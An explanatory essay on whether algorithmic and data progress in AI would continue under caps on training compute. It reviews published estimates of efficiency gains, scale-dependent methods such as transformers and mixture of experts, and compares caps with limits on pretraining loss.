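# Whether algorithmic progress continues under caps on training compute

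## What would a cap on training compute limit?

A cap on training compute is a legal or voluntary limit on the computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its supporters want to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and oversight have time to keep up. Computation is convenient to regulate because, as the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, a regulator can count it, estimate it before training starts and check it afterwards. But models also improve when researchers find better methods and data, which get more capability from the same computation. Researchers disagree about whether this progress would continue under a cap, partly because testing new methods also takes computation.

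### How computation becomes capability

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes training a predictor on a very large body of data as the heart of modern AI. Post-training follows and now consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the chief science officer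 of the AI company Anthropic, describes post-training as the stage at which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A FLOP count is a total, whereas chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common approximation is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Pretraining such a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

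With more compute, a developer can train a bigger model, train on more text, or do both, and each of these reduces the model's prediction errors. Researchers measure those errors with the loss, which is the average, over text the model has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. To compare models over time, a developer needs a fixed set of unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI takes its set from its own code.

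Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, along curves known as scaling laws. A model's abilities are harder to forecast. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic before performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Still, more compute has generally improved models reliably enough that developers kept increasing it. A cap would stop this growth, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds* puts at four- to fivefold a year for notable models between 2010 and 2024.

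### Algorithmic progress as extra compute

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, about five years later. The two took the same amount of training compute, but in a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, the newer model does far better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The difference came from algorithmic progress, meaning changes in method or data that reach the same capability with less training compute. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because cleaner and better-targeted data may account for much of the gain, so "software progress" is the preferred term in Epoch AI's essay.

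Researchers measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old methods would have needed to perform as well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so a year of new methods brought a gain of about 3.3.

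Effective compute combines the two sources of progress:

E = A × T

Here T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. With 2025 as the reference (A = 1), the 2026 model has

E = 3.3 × (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP,

ten times the 2025 figure, of which a factor of 3 came from more compute and 3.3 from better methods. A cap holds T still. If A went on rising at the old pace, capability would go on rising with it, though more slowly than before.

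The formula treats A and T as independent, but they may not be. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. Davidson's example, again with made-up numbers, is the "mixture of experts" design, which splits a network into parts and runs only a few of them for each token. It might save about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and three quarters in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example of the two yearly models, Davidson supposes that the 2026 methods, used in a run of 2025's size, would match only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the old ones. Their gain would then be 2.5 instead of 3.3. A main point of dispute is how much this effect shrinks real algorithmic progress when T stops growing.

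The way researchers measure A can also mislead. Many estimates track how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this catch-up algorithmic progress. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can make catch-up very fast while doing little to advance the frontier. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. A laboratory that already has the world's best model has no better model to distill, so a high catch-up rate does not by itself show that the frontier would keep advancing under a cap.

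### Final runs, experiments and results

Before a developer trains a model for release, its researchers test ideas on many smaller models, such as a new layer, a different mix of data, or a different learning rate schedule. The operations used in these tests are called experiment compute. Estimates of "training compute" usually exclude experiment compute, and often post-training too, and count only the final pretraining run.

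The distinction matters because the two pools of compute do different jobs. Compute in the final run is T. Experiment compute goes into finding the methods that raise A. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas. With X for experiment compute, it reads

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ, with β and λ both above zero.

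The exponent λ represents how more experiments speed up progress, and β represents how each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If X stays flat in this model, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth slows each year. A developer has to keep increasing X for A to grow at a steady rate. This is an assumption about how research works, and the real strength of the effect is an empirical question, but the equation shows why it matters which pool a cap reaches.

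A per-run cap limits the training compute of any single model, but not the total compute used for experiments. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could run a thousand experiments of 10²² FLOP each, or a million. The cap does rule out tests above the cap, which some ideas need. According to Epoch AI's essay, Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, remarked that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale.

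A research compute cap limits all the compute a developer uses to improve its models, so final training runs and experiments draw on the same allowance. A developer could still train a very large model, up to the size of the allowance, by giving up experiments. This is the only limit considered here that directly restricts the search for better algorithms.

A limit on pretraining loss applies to the result of training and restricts neither pool. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version, in which developers agree not to train any model with a lower perplexity than today's for at least some months. They could spend as much compute as they liked on experiments, but could not use what they learned to pretrain a better predictor. The limit therefore covers gains in both A and T, while a compute cap covers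 only gains in T. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment by a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, who prefers the loss limit to a limit on compute alone for this reason.

A limit on loss would not capture gains from post-training, because reinforcement learning changes what a model can do without changing the loss of the pretrained model underneath. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. These gains also look large in models with publicly downloadable weights. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a line to 19 such models and found that, at constant perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines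 many benchmarks into one scale, rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores rose overall. Nobody has capped perplexity yet, though, and companies under a real limit would presumably push harder on post-training than these developers did.

### Two kinds of overhang

People who object to caps often warn of an overhang, meaning capability that developers could gain quickly once a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude of training compute. The term covers two stockpiles, and which one builds up depends on the kind of limit.

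Suppose a per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP stays in force for some years, during which methods become ten times as efficient and the largest company acquires enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the new methods work equally well at every scale.) The company can use the better methods immediately in runs of the permitted size, so effective compute climbs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ while the cap is still in place. It cannot use the extra chips in a single run until the cap ends, when they add another factor of ten and effective compute jumps to 10²⁸. This jump is a hardware overhang. The better methods don't contribute to it because they are already in use.

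If the cap instead limited loss, at the level that 10²⁶ FLOP reached with the old methods, better algorithms would let the company reach that limit with 10²⁵ FLOP but not produce a better pretrained model. Effective compute in pretraining would stay at 10²⁶ for the whole period. When the limit ended, the company could apply the improved methods and the additional chips together, and effective compute would jump a hundredfold, to 10²⁸, instead of the tenfold jump after a cap on compute. The same would happen under a cap on capability, if it worked. According to Lorica, Anthropic has raised this problem with limits on pretraining, since laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

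A compute cap therefore allows more progress while it lasts than a loss limit does, and leaves a smaller jump for later. Real cases would be less clear-cut. Chips that a company is not allowed to combine into one large run could still serve customers or run experiments, though a company with no prospect of larger runs might buy fewer of them. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements only become worthwhile at larger scales. Any of these that researchers discovered during a compute cap would go unused until it ended.

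### Three answers in dispute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. On this view, researchers can develop many important methods in experiments much smaller than a frontier training run, and a cap would not limit those experiments.

Progress might instead stall or slow sharply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gain to a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale, and a cap would end the growth in training runs that increased those benefits. Discovering new innovations may also require large runs, if only they can show whether an idea that worked in a small run works at scale.

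Research might also shift towards advances that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classes as compute-independent because they already help in small runs. Progress would then slow while researchers switched to these methods, and afterwards continue at a pace that depends on how many of them remain to be found.

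## How fast has algorithmic progress been?

By most published estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, but the error bars across the estimates that Epoch AI collected run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The range is this wide partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" for several different quantities, some of which have little bearing on what would happen under a cap.

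### Crediting algorithms with what compute does not explain

The most direct way to measure progress is to repeat an old achievement with new methods. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best image-recognition model of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally. That is equivalent to effective compute doubling every 16 months, but Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the estimate depends heavily on the target. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because early developers could have reached it by adding a little compute. They seem responsible for nearly all the progress if the target is so hard that the old methods might have needed an absurd amount of compute. The choice of benchmark and threshold can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

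In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted one equation to models of many sizes and dates instead of choosing a single target. Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimated how much the loss falls when developers use bigger models and more text, and credited any further improvement over time to better methods.

Their starting point was a standard scaling law:

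L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to the finite amount of text. To bring in algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

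N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are yearly growth rates. In this equation, a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so better methods make effective compute grow at the rate a + b. As an invented example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

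The researchers gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had all the information the equation needs. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out data. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At 8.4 months per halving, the compute needed falls by a little under threefold a year.

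The later conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a wider interval, about 2 to 22 months, because it covers all the equations the researchers tried. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, alongside roughly million-fold growth in physical compute. They also gave a reason to doubt the 22,000-fold figure, which is that no later model in their data matched an earlier one with even 10,000 times less compute. Few people in 2014 trained a model large enough for such a comparison, so the figure depends on how 2014's methods would have performed at a scale at which nobody used them.

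### When laboratories choose their own scale

The equation gives every model published on the same date the same algorithmic quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ in quality and that they decide how much to scale up after seeing how good their methods are. The problem is easiest to see in a simplified equation that has only data in it:

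ln L = ln B − β ln D − γ(Y − Y₀)

The coefficient β measures how much the loss falls as the dataset grows, and γ measures how much it falls each year with the dataset held fixed. The rate of algorithmic progress is γ/β, the yearly growth in data that would have reduced the loss by the same amount. Any error in β therefore causes an error in the estimated rate.

If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, a regression attributes some of the improvement from methods to data. It then overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. But a laboratory with excellent methods may need less data to beat its competitors, and if that is common, the bias is reversed. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

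There is some evidence on which case is closer to reality. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the data give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If the experimental value is right, their rate of progress is about nine times too high, and the compute requirement halves about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass calculation and accepts that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. Still, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, wrote in Epoch AI's essay that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

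A halving time of six years is hard to reconcile with the large gains seen in models of similar size, so the calculation is more useful as a warning than as an alternative estimate. To address the problem, Whitfill suggests running experiments or finding cases in which something other than algorithmic quality determined how much compute a laboratory used.

### Estimates for recent models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a partial way around this problem. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, an approach that Epoch AI also uses for its Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

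C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within three families from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family contains models of several sizes that share a training recipe, so differences within a family mostly show the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of that size improves capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

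The estimate of k is weak because it uses only twelve models. The yearly gain is about fourfold using k from Llama 2 alone and about twentyfold using k from Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much, and they give a full range of 1- to 50-fold. When they instead estimated k from every model with a known compute figure, the gain for the most capable models dropped to 2.7-fold. They expected a drop because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, which raises the estimate of k and so lowers the estimated gain.

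The same data provide a rough historical analogue of a cap. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to the equation, better methods would have delivered about 0.3 units of that with training compute held constant. A cruder check, comparing models once near the frontier with later ones that used about the same training compute, gives a median improvement of 0.4 units a year. By either estimate, capability at fixed training compute has been rising more than half as fast as capability at the frontier.

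However, it would be risky to expect the same under a real cap, because the developers of these models could learn from the outputs of larger ones and had more compute for experiments each year. The estimates are also uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for the equation and from 0.1 to 1.6 for the direct comparison.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression divides each score into four parts: the effects of training compute, release period (methods the whole field shares) and developer (its "secret sauce"), and factors specific to the individual model.

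The regression measures performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds, and release in the last of three periods instead of the first adds 0.69. Shared methods therefore improved performance as much as increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so the rate is between three- and fourfold a year. Progress may not have been steady, though, because the full gain had already appeared by the middle period.

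Differences between developers were larger than this shared gain. Some developers would have needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to get the same results. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A single rate of progress for the whole field averages over these differences.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. The log-odds of a correct answer were 2.5 higher for GPT-4.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency relative to other OpenAI models subtracted 1.3. Compute alone could account for the entire improvement, and the researchers conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing so fast.

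This comparison depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the contribution of compute would drop from 2.9 to 2.1 and GPT-4.5 would look much less wasteful. Mertens and colleagues reran their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from the same source, and compute was still the dominant factor. A bigger limitation is that they excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. In the data behind *A Rosetta Stone*, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

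### What reasoning training added

Reasoning models learn during post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covers only pretraining, and later studies capture post-training only partly, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. In a 2025 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models achieved results on some benchmarks that would otherwise have taken about ten times as much pretraining compute. These benchmarks include GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition math problems).

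This tenfold gain was a single step, not a yearly rate. It also comes from subjects in which working step by step helps a great deal, and part of it requires extra compute each time the model answers, because the model reasons for longer. But it does show that a change in training can give a large boost without a larger pretraining run. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that growth in frontier capability roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a few months before the first reasoning models. This evidence of an acceleration is suggestive at best, because when they applied the same procedure to simulated data without an acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

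Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that software, including post-training, improved about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He based this judgement on the published estimates and a few case studies, including a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b that implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year. Ho acknowledges that his number might vary from day to day.

Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) pooled four estimates and arrived at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could support. The result is therefore less informative about training. Tadepalli notes that the underlying sources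 differ by an order of magnitude. They also rest on data from before 2026, so they miss the recent acceleration in pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe.

### Catching up is easier than moving ahead

The highest rates come from studies of catch-up progress. In MIRI's study, Aaron Scher took about a dozen capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks, using data from March 2023 to September 2025. For each level, he found the first model to reach it, then tracked the later models that did so with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level, and by a factor of almost 60 in a weighted average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

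Critics replied that a few inefficient models drove the result. They argued that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 reached their scores through sheer compute, so almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough. Comparisons between individual models can indeed distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200-million-fold.

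Scher repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so these models raise the average but do not account for the trend. The results for single levels still vary widely, from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI reports Scher's overall estimate as twentyfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Distillation is only one reason catch-up is fast. A developer who is catching up also knows that the goal is achievable and may know which methods worked. Selection matters too, because the catch-up rate is based on the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute, while the developer of a new frontier model cares more about being first than about saving compute.

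Using a single dataset, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute required to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score (15% after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Over about the same period, the methods available to everyone improved only 7.5-fold.

The table sets the main estimates side by side. Totals and one-off gains are marked as such, and the other rates are yearly.

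| Source | Quantity | Period | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet in image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44× in total, about 1.7× a year | Depends on the target chosen |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | About 3× | Assumes equal algorithmic quality across laboratories at any date |
| Whitfill | The same, with β taken from experiments | 2012–2023 | About 1.1× | First-pass figure; β may differ for other reasons |
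| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute for a given capability, frontier models | 2023–2025 | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | Effect of compute comes from twelve Llama models |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gain from methods shared across the field | 2022–2025 | 7.5× in total, 3× to 4× a year | No reasoning models; some compute figures are guesses |
| Ho and Berg | Gain from early reasoning training | One step, from late 2024 | About 10×, once | Benchmarks that suit reasoning |
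| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | Recent years | About 10× (2× to 50×) | A judgement, with little data on post-training |
| MIRI (Scher) | Compute to match an existing model | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to almost 60× (weighted average) | Sensitive to inefficient first models |

Using the wrong row would badly distort a forecast about a cap. Suppose a per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP lasts three years. If methods at the frontier improve threefold a year, the best permitted model at the end will have 27 times the effective compute of the best one at the start. At 16-fold a year, it would have about 4,000 times as much. But the 16-fold rate describes how fast the compute needed to copy the leaders' past results falls. It implies that a capability first reached with 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 2 × 10²² FLOP three years later. A cap could therefore hold back the frontier while existing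 capabilities spread quickly to developers with few chips.

Even the lower frontier rates may be too high for a world with a cap, because researchers measured them while training runs were growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly calculates that if compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a very small run by current standards, the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency lengthens from about 8 months to about 13. Almost all of the remaining progress comes from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, on which today's language models are based. This fits with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traces most of the measured gain to two innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

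### How much of the gain is better data?

A tenfold yearly gain sounds implausible given what has changed inside the models. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer methods should be about a million times as efficient. Yet Epoch AI's essay points out that the two designs do not look that different. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and newer ways of handling attention and word position, but it is hard to see how these could add up to a factor of a million.

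Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of the missing factor is data. Early developers trained on raw web text. Later developers filter it, adjust the mix of sources and add synthetic text written by other models, often aimed at tasks they want the model to do well. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic data, as one example. Developers also appear to think data matters, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it, including on practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

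The statistical evidence is weaker. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues split their estimate in two, most of the gain came from using data, rather than parameters, more efficiently, as we would expect if Millidge is right. But the intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models and models that rely on synthetic data still find very fast progress, which is evidence against data as the full explanation. These exclusions are imperfect, because developers often don't disclose how they made their training data.

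How much a cap would limit improvements in data depends on where the better data comes from. Developers could still filter web text and pay experts to write problems under a per-run limit. But when a smaller model is trained on synthetic data from a stronger one, its efficiency comes partly from compute that its developer, or somebody else, used on the stronger model. Like distillation, synthetic data would help developers who are catching up more than it would help the leaders.

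Recent progress gives some support to the view that better data can improve capabilities without larger training runs. Anson Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Innovations that help only in larger runs cannot easily explain this improvement, and Ho considers better data the more likely cause.

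## Do better algorithms help if training runs stop growing?

Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so their savings grew as runs did, even without new inventions. A cap would stop that growth. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, these growing savings may account for much of the measured algorithmic progress, and most earlier studies did not allow for them.

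The most detailed evidence is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained older and newer designs side by side and tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Their latest revision accounts for a gain of 3,360-fold, most of it from two changes that help more as runs grow. (An earlier version gave a total of 21,400-fold, and Forethought's estimate in the previous section rests on that version.)

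### Small gains that do not multiply

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one component of a model with an older one and measure how much worse the model performs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is a poor loss, equivalent to guessing among 200 equally likely tokens.

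Most of the newer components saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, cut compute by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a better optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) by a factor of 1.67. The largest single gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Different learning rate schedules made almost no difference.

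If these gains were independent, they would multiply. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, they would make the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes introduced after the original 2017 transformer, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Removing one part from a system designed around it exaggerates what that part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the measured gains from 7.9 to 5.9 and from 1.33 to 2.7, but both are still smaller than the products.

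Some innovations are hard to test in such a small model, so the researchers took rough values from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total for small models to about 76, still 290 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain.

### A lead that grows with scale

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer compares each token directly with the ones before it. To see how the two designs respond to more compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million. They then fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

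L − 1.9 = k / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have. The constants k and α differ between designs. A larger α means the loss falls faster as compute grows, and α came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Because of this difference, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. If we set the two curves equal, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute.

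The smaller changes showed hardly any such effect. When the researchers put the older versions of four components back into the transformer, α was 0.089, almost the same as for the modern version. Changing the optimizer made little difference to the slope either.

*On the Origin* identifies one other scale-dependent change, by calculation rather than experiment. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase both equally. Following the older advice wastes a larger share of compute as scale increases. By the formula in *On the Origin*, a developer who followed it wasted about a fifth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but used about seven times as much as necessary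 in a run of 10²³ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7-fold and everything else gives about 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total when measured by logarithms, which is the fair way to divide credit among gains that multiply. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

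The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the researchers extrapolated from runs of about 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger. They also tested how the total would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% wider or narrower. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when the curves had to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million without that constraint. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests.

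Researchers have also published little on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. Similarly, researchers long thought that one simple optimizer was much worse than its rivals for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed that gap. The finding that the transformer's lead grew from 7.9 to 29 within the range of the experiments is much more secure than any claim about 2023.

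The study also covers nothing after 2023. Forethought argues that, even for the period it covers, the study may understate scale dependence because it treats mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. One later study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another estimates a twentyfold gain at only 10²⁰, though both find that the gain grows with compute. Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning also grows with compute, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, but nobody has measured this properly. Some other methods become less useful as compute grows. One study finds that filtering training data helps in small runs but becomes counterproductive with enough compute.

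### Progress that depends on the baseline

Scale dependence also makes a rate of progress ambiguous, because the rate depends on which design is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same design but about four times as much compute. Each model is twice as efficient as a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token. That advantage stays the same every year, so algorithmic progress relative to the dense transformer is zero. Relative to an LSTM, the advantage grows by 63% a year because the runs get bigger, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

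These are the same models, and nobody has invented anything between one year and the next. If a cap stopped compute from growing, the 63% would also drop to zero. A forecast that assumes a historical rate will continue under a cap could therefore be counting progress that came entirely from larger runs.

However, training runs capped at 10²⁶ FLOP would still be large, so developers would keep all the benefits that scale-dependent methods already provide at that size and lose only further growth in those benefits. A newly discovered method of the same kind would also deliver its full gain at that scale immediately. If developers had still been using LSTMs in 2023 and had only then discovered the transformer, the extrapolation suggests it would have cut the compute they needed by a factor of several hundred, even if training runs had not grown.

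Forethought similarly argues that scale dependence could raise or lower how much progress we should expect at constant compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect less of it. But each new scale may make new methods worthwhile, and there could be more of them at 10²⁶ FLOP than at the scales researchers have studied. On balance, Forethought concludes that limits on the size of training runs would work better than earlier proposals assumed. One of these, for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and used this to argue for restrictions on algorithmic research too.

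### Methods that help small models

The transformer dominates the results of Gundlach and colleagues, but algorithms could still bring useful gains during a long period without another invention of that size. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago looked for methods that help regardless of scale. They used nanoGPT, a simple open-source program for training models like OpenAI's GPT-2, to train models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each method's gain from the number of steps it took to match the final loss of a baseline model without it. A gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient.

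| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
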